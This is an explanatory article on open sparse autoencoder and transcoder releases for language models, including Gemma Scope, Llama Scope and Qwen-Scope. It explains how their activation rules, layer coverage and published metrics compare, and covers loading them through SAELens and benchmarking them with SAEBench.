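# Gemma Scope and other open sparse autoencoder releases: what they contain, how they compare and whom they help

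## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what kinds are in these releases?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a short list of active directions, many of which people can label. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, train SAEs on language models to find out which concepts a model represents at a given moment. Training them takes a lot of computing power, and several organisations have published theirs for others to use. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 and Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, both for its Gemma models. OpenAI published SAEs for GPT-2. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published SAEs for Meta's Llama models, as did Fudan University with Llama Scope. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen-Scope in 2026. A set of SAEs released together for one model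 or model family is called a suite.

### Many concepts, few neurons

These language models are all transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which fetches information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information from each layer to the next. At any point in the network, the model's state for one token is a vector of numbers called an activation.

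A neuron, a single coordinate of such a vector, usually doesn't stand for one thing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a model stores more features (concepts) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The overlaps seldom cause trouble because few features are present on any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks, including one that had to fit five features into two dimensions.

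### Encoder and decoder

If features are overlapping directions of which only a few are present at once, then one can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activations. That is the job of an SAE. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, it consists of two equations:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here x is the activation, a vector of n numbers. The encoder matrix W_enc and the bias b_enc turn it into M numbers, the pre-activations, one for each hidden unit. The function σ sets most of these to zero, which gives f(x). Each of the M columns of the decoder matrix W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of those columns, weighted by f(x), plus a constant offset b_dec. M is much larger than n. In the smallest SAEs of *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for instance, n is 2,048, M is about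 32,000, and f(x) can have at most 50 or 100 nonzero entries.

Lieberum and colleagues call a hidden unit together with its direction a "latent", and reserve "feature" for the concept that the latent may or may not capture. This distinction is useful, although much of the literature, including *Llama Scope* (2024), uses "feature" for both. The number of latents, M, is the SAE's width, and the full set of directions is its dictionary. Training uses no labels for the latents. A person or another language model adds them afterwards by looking at the texts on which a latent fires.

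### Sparsity against fidelity

An SAE has to reconstruct x well with few active latents. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) points out that, for a given training method and width, using fewer active latents usually makes the reconstruction worse. Three numbers describe where an SAE sits on this trade-off.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser representation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error between x and x̂, divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. An FVU of zero means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of one means x̂ is no better than the constant guess. Delta loss is how much the language model's error in predicting the next token (the cross-entropy loss) rises when x̂ replaces the real activation.

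*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the FVU of two Gemma Scope SAEs of equal width, both for layer 6 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The FVU is 0.226 for the SAE with an L0 of 38 and 0.186 for the one with an L0 of 76. Doubling the number of active latents therefore recovered about four more percentage points of the variance.

SAEs with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. In Gemma Scope, FVU is roughly the same wherever in a layer the SAE reads, but delta loss is consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that this is because all information from earlier layers reaches later ones through that stream, so even a small error there significantly harms the model's predictions. A single MLP's output is only a small addition to the stream, so errors in reconstructing it matter less.

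The choice of baseline can also make an SAE look better than it is. Some papers report the share of the loss that an SAE recovers compared with setting the activation to zero, which severely damages the model's predictions. OpenAI's largest SAE, with 16 million latents on GPT-4, scored 98.2% on that measure. Yet Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, calculated that GPT-4 running on the reconstruction predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They also note that a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction doesn't prove that the latents are useful. An infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active latent per token by having a direction for every possible activation, but it would explain nothing.

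### Why an SAE fits one place only

An SAE is specific to the model, layer and site (attention output, MLP output or residual stream) whose activations it was trained on. Sometimes this is because vector sizes differ between models. An encoder for vectors of 2,048 numbers cannot take the 4,096-number vectors of a larger Qwen model. Within one model, residual stream vectors are the same size at every layer, but the direction that represents a given feature changes. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained one shared dictionary on all 18 layers of a model at Anthropic and tracked each latent's direction across them. The directions were far more stable than chance would produce, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the latent remained strong.

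SAEs trained on a base model (after pretraining only) can be adapted to its instruction-tuned version (after further training to follow instructions). For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took the base models' SAEs and trained them a little further on chat conversations. They relied on earlier DeepMind results that most latents carry over from the base model to the instruction-tuned one.

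A suite's coverage of layers and sites therefore matters a good deal. A researcher who wants to detect one concept may need only a single SAE at a middle layer, but following a computation through the network requires an SAE at every layer, and probably at more than one site. The researcher has to train any SAEs the suite lacks.

### Three activation rules

The releases differ most visibly in σ, the rule that determines which latents count as active.

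The oldest rule is ReLU, which sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones as they are. ReLU alone gives too many active latents, so the training loss adds an L1 penalty, a charge proportional to the sum of all latent values:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x)

The coefficient λ controls the strength of the penalty on latent activity. Because the L1 penalty depends on how large each activation is, as well as whether it is nonzero, training shrinks every activation towards zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the dilemma with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present and low, but still above zero, when the feature is absent. With plain ReLU, the latent activates in both cases. Lowering the bias can remove the false activations, but it reduces every true activation by the same amount.

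TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language-model SAEs, keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error, and the user sets L0 directly instead of tuning λ. Large SAEs also suffer from dead latents, which stop firing during training. Up to 90% of latents died in OpenAI's runs without countermeasures. Gao and colleagues reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to model the remaining reconstruction error. Qwen-Scope's recipe includes the same auxiliary loss.

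JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. A pre-activation above θ passes unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train such SAEs with a penalty on the count of active latents itself:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

This removes the pressure to shrink but makes the threshold θ harder to train. Gradient descent relies on the slope of the loss with respect to θ, and on almost any single token that slope is zero, because no pre-activation lies exactly at the threshold. Averaged over all tokens, the loss does change smoothly, because raising θ slightly always switches off a few borderline activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this average effect with straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial slope whenever a pre-activation falls within a narrow window around θ. Switching off a borderline activation makes the reconstruction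 somewhat worse but lowers the sparsity penalty by λ, and the threshold settles where these two effects balance.

For example, an SAE with four latents might process two tokens. Token A has pre-activations of 3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.2, and token B has pre-activations of 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05.

| Rule | Latent values on A | Latent values on B | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 | 4 |
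| ReLU, all biases lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| TopK, K = 2 | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0 | 0.7, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

The last three rows have the same L0 but are quite different descriptions. TopK keeps exactly two latents per token, so it drops a value of 0.9 on token A and keeps one of 0.3 on token B. JumpReLU keeps three latents on A and one on B. The ReLU with lowered biases keeps the same latents as JumpReLU but outputs 0.2 where the pre-activation was 0.7.

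Gao and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed K for every token is probably suboptimal. BatchTopK addresses this by ranking the pre-activations of a whole batch of tokens together and keeping K per token on average. With the two tokens above and K = 2, it would keep the four largest of the eight values (3.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.7), the same values JumpReLU keeps. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) confirms on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 activations that the number of active latents varies across tokens when allowed to. Outside training there may be no batch to rank, so a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, and the SAE then works as a JumpReLU SAE.

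### Which release uses which rule

OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs and Qwen-Scope use TopK, while both Gemma Scope releases use JumpReLU. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate JumpReLU suite, modelled on Gemma Scope, for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models.

The Fudan team trained the Llama Scope SAEs with a modified TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU. In training, the ranking takes into account the length of each latent's decoder column, so it reflects how much the latent would add to the reconstruction rather than its raw pre-activation, which can be small for a latent with a long column. K starts at the dimension of the activation and gradually falls to its final value. Because of the conversion, a user who loads a Llama Scope SAE gets a threshold rule and a variable number of latents per token, just as with Gemma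 Scope. The "TopK" and "JumpReLU" suites are therefore more alike than their labels imply, though their SAEs were trained differently. Conversion can make an SAE worse. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE works as well with a threshold as with TopK only while L0 stays below the K used in training; above that, the threshold does worse.

EleutherAI used MultiTopK, another way around the fixed K, in one of its two SAE sets for Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs in that set have 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions; the set with 32 times as many doesn't use MultiTopK. Ordinary TopK training overfits to its K, so reconstruction gets substantially worse when a user later allows many more latents. MultiTopK adds up the reconstruction losses for several values of K. OpenAI's example is the loss at K plus one eighth of the loss at 4K. The resulting SAE works at many sparsity levels,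 but its result at the original K is slightly worse.

Gemma Scope 2 refines JumpReLU in two ways. First, its penalty grows with the square of the difference between the number of active latents (L0) and a target, so the developers can aim for a specific L0, such as 50. Second, it adds a penalty on latents that fire too often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that latents active on more than 10% of tokens are rare but tend to be harder to interpret. McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of the second penalty can eliminate them entirely.

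### What Gemma Scope 2 adds

Widening an SAE's dictionary causes feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on some cases that a more specific latent covers. Better thresholds do not fix this. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of increasing width for a small language model of children's stories. With 300 latents, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and women's names. With 1,000, a new latent fired on the name "Lily", and the general latent no longer did. Absorption happens because training for sparsity favors firing the specific latent alone over firing both. When specific latents replace the general one completely, it is called feature splitting.

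Matryoshka training, named after the Russian dolls, counters both. The first few latents have to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on up to the full width. The loss adds up the errors from all these reconstructions. This keeps the early latents general but makes overall reconstruction slightly worse. Gemma Scope 2 uses this method for its SAEs, and McDougall and colleagues find that latents with low index numbers do fire more often, although the order is far from strict.

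The remaining additions serve people who want to trace computations. An SAE describes what is present at one point; it does not describe how the model got there. A transcoder, which Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed for this purpose, reads the input of an MLP and predicts its output through a sparse layer of latents. If one holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers is linear, so a researcher can calculate how much one contributes to the other. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, added a direct linear path from input to output:

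ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

Here ŷ is the predicted MLP output. The term W_skip x models the linear part of the MLP's computation, so the latents can model the rest. Gemma Scope 2 includes these skip transcoders alongside plain ones.

Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders cover several layers instead of one. With single-layer SAEs, a feature that persists through ten layers shows up as ten latents in ten different SAEs, and a feature that several layers build jointly may not show up cleanly in any of them. A crosscoder is an SAE with one set of latents for several layers at once. Gemma Scope 2 has "weakly causal" crosscoders, which span four layers per model. Each latent reads from one layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers. According to *fmxcoders*, only one or two layers effectively drive the average latent in a standard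 crosscoder, even though it can read from all the layers the crosscoder covers.

A cross-layer transcoder does the same for MLPs. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces a model's MLPs with such a transcoder and draws graphs of which latents led to a given output. Google DeepMind provides cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. In the company's comparison, they gave sparser graphs than single-layer transcoders. Sparser graphs are easier to read but may be less accurate. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model whose workings were known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. It then matches the model's output but misrepresents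 how the model computed it, and common sparsity penalties encourage this. The evidence that this happens in real language models is preliminary, but for some behaviours single-layer and cross-layer transcoders imply sharply different circuits.

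## What does each release contain, and for which models?

An SAE fits only one place in one model, so a release helps a project only if it covers the model, layers and sites that the project studies. The table below shows what the main releases cover, including the suites introduced above and the SAEs that Goodfire, an interpretability company, published for two Llama models. Widths are in units of 1,024 latents, so 16K means 16,384. "All three sites" means attention output, MLP output and residual stream. A dash marks a detail missing from the developer's announcement.

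| Release | Date | Models | Layers and sites | Widths | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | June 2024 | GPT-2 small | All 12 layers, all three sites | 32K, 128K | OpenWebText | MIT |
| EleutherAI's Llama SAEs | From mid-2024 | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | Partial: residual stream for Llama 3, some MLPs for Llama 3.1 | 128K, 256K | 8.5 billion tokens | MIT (one Llama 3.1 set) |
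| Gemma Scope | July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | All layers and sites of 2B and 9B, three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | 4 to 16 billion tokens | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | All 32 layers, all three sites, transcoders | 32K, 128K | SlimPajama sample | Apache 2.0 |
| Goodfire's SAEs | January 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 of the 70B model | – | – | – |
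| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, base and instruction-tuned | All layers, all three sites, transcoders | 16K to 1M | Pretraining text, then chats | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | All layers, residual stream only | 32K to 128K | 0.5 billion tokens | – |

The three licences in the table let anyone use, change and redistribute the SAE weights, including commercially, but they don't cover the language models. Lieberum and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 has its own custom licence, so a user of Gemma Scope has to accept two sets of terms.

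### GPT-2 small and GPT-4

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, was a standard test subject for interpretability before the larger suites appeared. The *GPT2-Small* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, lists six sets of SAEs for the model, dated between December 2023 and July 2024. Two are OpenAI's.

OpenAI released its later set with the paper by Gao and colleagues. The accompanying example code lists five places in each layer: the hidden neurons inside the MLP, the attention output, the residual stream after attention, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. Researchers can therefore see the residual stream before and after the MLP adds its output, whereas Gemma Scope and Llama Scope read it only after the MLP. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* page offers the attention SAEs at both widths, 32K and 128K. The licence in the table comes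 from There's An AI For That, a directory of AI tools.

Gao and colleagues trained their autoencoders on passages of only 64 tokens, so latents that depend on text several paragraphs back could not form. The *Llama Scope* team cut its documents at 1,024 tokens.

OpenAI published much less of its GPT-4 work. Its largest GPT-4 SAE was trained on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. OpenAI released the training code and a visualizer for that SAE's latents, but released SAE weights only for open models. Users can therefore see texts that activate a GPT-4 latent, but they can't run the SAE on new text or use it to change the model's behaviour. The SAE weights would be of little use without GPT-4's own weights, which OpenAI keeps private.

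### Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

When Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope on July 31, most published SAE work on larger models covered the residual stream at a single layer. Gemma Scope covers all three sites in every layer of two base models, Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers), with two widths at each site. That makes 408 SAEs, and another 23 cover extra widths and models. Lieberum and colleagues trained each at several levels of sparsity, which brings the release to over 2,000 SAEs. The main release alone has more than 30 million latents, although many probably overlap.

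This coverage is enough to follow a computation through either base model from the first layer to the last. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, residual stream SAEs come in seven widths, doubling from 16K to 1M. Researchers can use these to study feature splitting, by taking a general latent from the narrowest SAE and looking for the specific latents that replace it in the wider ones. Comparisons between the two models are more restricted because 16K is the only width that both have at every layer. The second full set is 64K for the 2B model and 128K for the 9B.

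Coverage beyond the 2B and 9B base models is limited. Gemma 2 27B has SAEs only on the residual stream at layers 10, 22 and 34, each 128K wide. Three layers are enough to detect concepts but not to trace computations. The 9B is the only instruction-tuned model with SAEs, also at three residual stream layers. This is a drawback for safety research, since refusals and most other chat behaviour come from the further training that base models lack. The only suite of transcoders is for the 2B base model, so anyone who wanted to trace MLP computations in the 9B had to train their own.

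Gemma Scope's attention SAEs also differ from OpenAI's in their input. They take the outputs of the individual attention heads, concatenated, before the layer mixes them into one vector, so one can see which heads a latent draws on. OpenAI's SAEs take the vector after mixing, so a latent's direction shows directly what attention adds to the residual stream. Two suites that both list "attention output" may therefore use different activations.

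Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced on December 19, fills most of the gaps in the first release. It covers ten models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of five sizes of Gemma 3. Every layer of every model, including the largest, now has twelve SAEs (three sites, two widths and two sparsity levels) and eight transcoders (two widths and two sparsity levels, with and without the skip connection).

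Four layers per model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a larger selection of SAEs, with widths of 16K, 64K and 256K, plus 1M for the residual stream, and three sparsity levels. For one combination of width and sparsity, McDougall and colleagues also provide versions trained from different random starting points. Researchers can use these to check whether an interesting latent appears in the other versions too or is an artifact of one training run.

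Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual stream SAEs with a medium L0, between 30 and 60, for most people who want to find or steer a behaviour. These exist only at the four selected layers. The set of SAEs that covers every layer has target L0s of 10 or 100, so at other layers users have to choose between a very sparse SAE and a fairly dense one. For tracing circuits, the announcement recommends the transcoders with skip connections, and suggests the 16K width because the computation required grows quickly with width on the larger models.

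McDougall and colleagues describe the kinds of text they trained the SAEs on but give no token count. For the base models, they used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. For the instruction-tuned models, they took user prompts from two public chat datasets and used replies written by the Gemma models instead of the datasets' original replies.

### Llama

*Llama Scope* comes closest to Gemma Scope in coverage, though it is for only one model. It has 256 dictionaries for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths. One of the four positions is the transcoder, so the "256 SAEs" in the paper are 192 SAEs and 64 transcoders. Together they have about 21 million latents. Llama Scope was the better equipped of the two 2024 suites for circuit work on a model of this size, because it has transcoders at every layer,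 while Gemma Scope has none for its 9B model.

Llama Scope offers only one SAE for each position and width, so users can't choose among several sparsity levels as they can with Gemma Scope. Llama Scope's only widths are 32K and 128K, and it has no SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model.

The Fudan team later added *Llama Scope R1*, a set of 32K-wide residual stream SAEs for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is available on Neuronpedia. DeepSeek made this model by training Llama 3.1 8B further on the written reasoning of its larger R1 model. Since Llama Scope has SAEs of the same width for the original, a researcher can look for latents that appear only after the reasoning training, though only in the residual stream.

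EleutherAI's Llama SAEs are best treated as individual SAEs rather than as a suite. The first set was trained on the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, with 32 latents per activation dimension. According to the model card, only the layer 24 SAE had finished training on all 8.5 billion tokens. The others were early checkpoints, last updated at 7,000 training steps, which isn't apparent from the repository's list of folders. A study that compared layer 24 with layer 10 would partly be comparing a finished SAE with an unfinished one.

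EleutherAI's *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* contains SAEs for only two parts of Llama 3.1 8B, the MLPs of layers 23 and 29. The wider set that uses MultiTopK is organised the same way, and its card gives layer 23's MLP as the example. Researchers can use these SAEs to study what the model computes in those two late MLPs, but two are not enough to trace where the inputs came from. EleutherAI's *Sparse Autoencoders* collection also covers much smaller models. It includes SAEs for three sizes of Pythia, EleutherAI's own family of research models, and both SAEs and skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and a small DeepSeek-R1 distillation.

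Goodfire focused instead on larger models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which is twice as large as the largest model in the Gemma and Qwen suites. The announcement doesn't specify layers or widths, but a repository list on Hugging Face, the site where most of these weights are stored, gives the 70B SAE a name ending in "l50", for layer 50. The same list includes a Goodfire SAE for layer 37 of the full DeepSeek-R1, which is larger still. Goodfire built on its earlier SAE for Llama 3 8B, which it had trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots. The company used these SAEs in its own product for controlling models, which may need only one good layer. They can't support layer-by-layer analysis of the 70B model, and no other release in the table covers that model.

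### Qwen

Qwen-Scope, unlike most of the other suites, comes from the models' own developer and covers its current generation. The five dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network, are Qwen3 1.7B and 8B and Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B. The two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, are Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, where "A3B" means about 3 billion parameters are active on any token.

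The "14 groups" are two for each of the seven models, and each group has one SAE per layer. The models have 272 layers in total, which makes 544 SAEs. For a dense model, both groups have a width of 16 times the activation's dimension and differ only in allowing 50 or 100 active latents, so a user can isolate the effect of doubling that number.

This comparison isn't possible for the mixture-of-experts models, where the first group has 32K latents with 50 active and the second has 128K with 100 active. If the second group reconstructs activations better, the cause could be the extra width, the extra active latents or both. Open SAEs for this architecture are rare, though, and none of the other suites in the table includes it.

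Qwen-Scope contains SAEs only for the residual stream, with no attention or MLP SAEs and no transcoders. It therefore suits detection and steering, which are most of what the Qwen team demonstrates with it, but tracing a circuit would require further training. In the mixture-of-experts models, the SAEs capture what the experts jointly added to the stream but not which expert added it. Six of the seven models are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5-27B, is instruction-tuned. No model is covered in both versions, so unlike Gemma Scope 2, the suite doesn't allow a comparison of the same model before and after instruction tuning. The JumpReLU suite by He, Wang and colleagues fills part of this gap by covering instruction-tuned Qwen3.

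Alibaba Cloud reports training Qwen-Scope on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from the models' pretraining data, which is few by the standards of the other suites. Gemma Scope used 4 billion for its narrowest SAEs and 8 billion for most others. A smaller sample contains fewer examples of rare concepts, so Qwen-Scope probably misses more of them, though the token count alone doesn't prove it. Alibaba Cloud does report that almost all of its SAEs ended training with a negligible number of dead latents.

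### SAELens as a common loader

Each of these groups stored its SAEs in its own file format, with its own names for layers and sites. SAELens is a free software library that hides most of these differences. It grew out of an early GPT-2 release, Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (February 2024), which contains 12 SAEs, one for each layer, with about 25,000 latents each. Bloom trained them on 300 million tokens of web text, compared with at least 4 billion tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope. Bloom also shared the training and loading code, but warned that "my codebase is pretty crazy right now".

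That code grew into the library that Decode Research's *SAELens* page now documents. A user names a release and one SAE in it, for example the 16K-wide SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The library downloads the weights and returns an object with an encode function, which turns activations into latent values, and a decode function, which turns those values back into activations. The same two functions work for every SAE in the library's registry. For a release in a different format, someone has to write a short converter once, and Decode Research asks people to contribute theirs. An SAE trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face needs no registry entry.

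Decode Research has kept adding to the registry, with Andy Arditi's SAEs for Llama and Qwen models in September 2025 and Temporal SAEs, a newer variant, in October (Decode Research, *Releases*, 2025). Bloom's Hugging Face account has OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, reformatted to load in SAELens, and the Gemma Scope 2 model card uses SAELens in its loading instructions. SAELens makes SAEs easier to distribute, but users have to judge their quality themselves. It also accepts any activation of the right length, so if someone feeds layer 20's residual stream to the SAE for layer 12, the code runs without an error and returns meaningless latents.

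### Newer models

On its own pages, Google mentions no counterpart to Qwen-Scope for Gemma 4. In August 2026 its developer documentation still listed Gemma Scope 2, which is for Gemma 3, as the current version. This fits the DeepMind team's statement when it released Gemma Scope 2 that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but hoped the release would be useful to others.

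Individual researchers have covered some of the newer models. Neuronpedia hosts SAEs by David Chanin, one of the developers of SAELens, for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B. Bartosz Cywinski contributed an SAE for Olmo 3 32B, and Arditi contributed a set for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight models from 2025. Goodfire also made an SAE at layer 15 of gpt-oss-20b for a hackathon.

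## Which SAEs work better, and can the releases be compared?

The developers' published test results can't show which suite is best, because the language models, test texts, sparsity levels and, in one case, the scoring formula differ.

### Why the published scores don't line up

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both report how much of an activation their SAEs reconstruct, but they divide the error by different things. In FVU, which Lieberum and colleagues use, the divisor is the error from always guessing the average activation, x̄. In the "explained variance" that *Llama Scope* reports, it is the squared length of the activation itself:

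Gemma Scope: FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Llama Scope: explained variance = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ ‖x‖²

Suppose a test text has two tokens, with activations (3, 1) and (3, −1), so the average activation is (3, 0). An SAE returns (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5). Its squared error is 0.25 on each token, while guessing the average would give an error of 1. The FVU is 0.25, so the SAE explains 75% of the variance. Llama Scope's formula instead divides the error by the activation's squared length, which is 10 for both tokens, and gives the same reconstruction 97.5%. A useless SAE that returned (3, 0) for every token would explain 0% of the variance but score 90% by Llama Scope's formula. The gap depends on how long the average activation is relative to the spread around it. This varies between models and layers, so there is no fixed conversion between the two scores.

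Delta loss means the same thing in both papers, but it depends on the language model and the text. The Fudan team measured it on 50 million tokens from SlimPajama, and Lieberum and colleagues on about 2 million tokens from the pretraining mix of the first Gemma model. When Lieberum and colleagues tried other kinds of text, delta loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect the Europarl result arose because the SAEs were trained mostly on English. Gemma Scope's reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage and then rises quickly, so testing on very short passages would make the SAEs look better.

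The two teams disagree about which site is easiest for SAEs. Gemma Scope's residual stream SAEs have the highest delta loss, but the Fudan team found that its own residual stream SAEs generally did better than those at other sites on L0, explained variance and delta loss. The choice of formula for explained variance might account for the difference on that metric, if the mean of the residual stream activations has a large norm, but it can't account for the difference in delta loss.

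### What the teams found in their own tests

Comparisons within one team's work are more informative, because the model and text stay fixed. The Fudan team trained TopK SAEs and older ReLU SAEs on the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 23 of Llama 3.1 8B, with all other settings equal. TopK cut L0 from about 150 to about 50 with equal or better fidelity. At the same L0, the 128K-wide SAEs reconstructed better than the 32K-wide ones. Some of the extra latents were new rather than recombinations of old ones. At layer 15, the wide SAE has a latent that fires only on Brexit, while the closest latent in the narrower SAEs covers historical movements in general.

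The gain in sparsity didn't make individual latents easier to understand. The team drew 768 latents from TopK and ReLU SAEs and had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 5, how consistent the pattern was across the 20 texts that activated each latent most strongly. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds. The researchers also checked a subset by hand and found no pattern in about 10% of those latents. These figures probably overstate how interpretable both kinds are, because a latent's strongest activations tend to fit its label better than its weak ones do.

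Human raters reached a similar result on Gemma 2 9B in the study that introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which also supplied Gemma Scope's interpretability results. They judged latents from 131K-wide SAEs at three layers and all three sites, and saw little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs calculate separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In a second test, a language model predicted each latent's activations from a written explanation, and the three types again performed similarly. Someone choosing between suites therefore has little reason to expect one of these activation rules to produce more readable latents than the others.

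For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the human raters with an automated test. A language model writes an explanation of a latent, then sorts a shuffled list of texts into those that activate it and those that don't. Scores were somewhat higher for latents that rarely fire. Raising L0 or width improved fidelity but had little effect on these scores. McDougall and colleagues add that researchers still have no agreed, reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

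### Do base-model SAEs work on chat models?

Most suites offer few or no SAEs for instruction-tuned models, so it matters whether SAEs trained on a base model still work on the tuned version. The Fudan team ran all 64 of its residual stream SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using about 4,000 chats from the WildChat dataset. Outside the final layer, neither delta loss nor L0 got significantly worse.

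Some results were better on the tuned model, such as delta loss for the 128K-wide SAE at layer 15, which was 0.090 compared with 0.162 on the base model. The team warns that this doesn't show a better fit, because the model's predictions on chats may be less sensitive to errors in the activations. The two figures probably also come from different text, since the suite's standard tests use pretraining text.

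Lieberum and colleagues ran a better-controlled test. They trained some SAEs on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and compared them with the base model's SAEs on 1,024 responses from the tuned model. The base SAEs increased the loss only slightly more than the SAEs trained on the tuned model, but they left more of the variance in its activations unexplained (a higher FVU). Lieberum and colleagues suggest that tuning mostly reweights existing features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little influence on the next token. If so, a small increase in loss is weak evidence that an SAE captures the new features, which may be the ones a safety researcher cares about.

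### SAEBench

Using the same tests for every SAE removes some of these problems. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained over 200 SAEs of seven kinds on identical data and ran eight tests on them. Several of the tests use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How much of the model's predictive ability survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
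| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can tell from a latent's description which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents classify a known concept, such as sentiment or profession |
| Absorption | How often specific latents take over cases from a general one, using words' first letters |
| RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak |
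| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous biology knowledge and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few latents stops a profession probe from relying on gender |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting one class's latents harms only that class's probe |

SAEBench covers SAEs trained on the residual stream at one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of the much smaller Pythia-160M, with widths from 4K to 65K and L0 from 20 to about 1,000. It also covers Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2B and 9B models.

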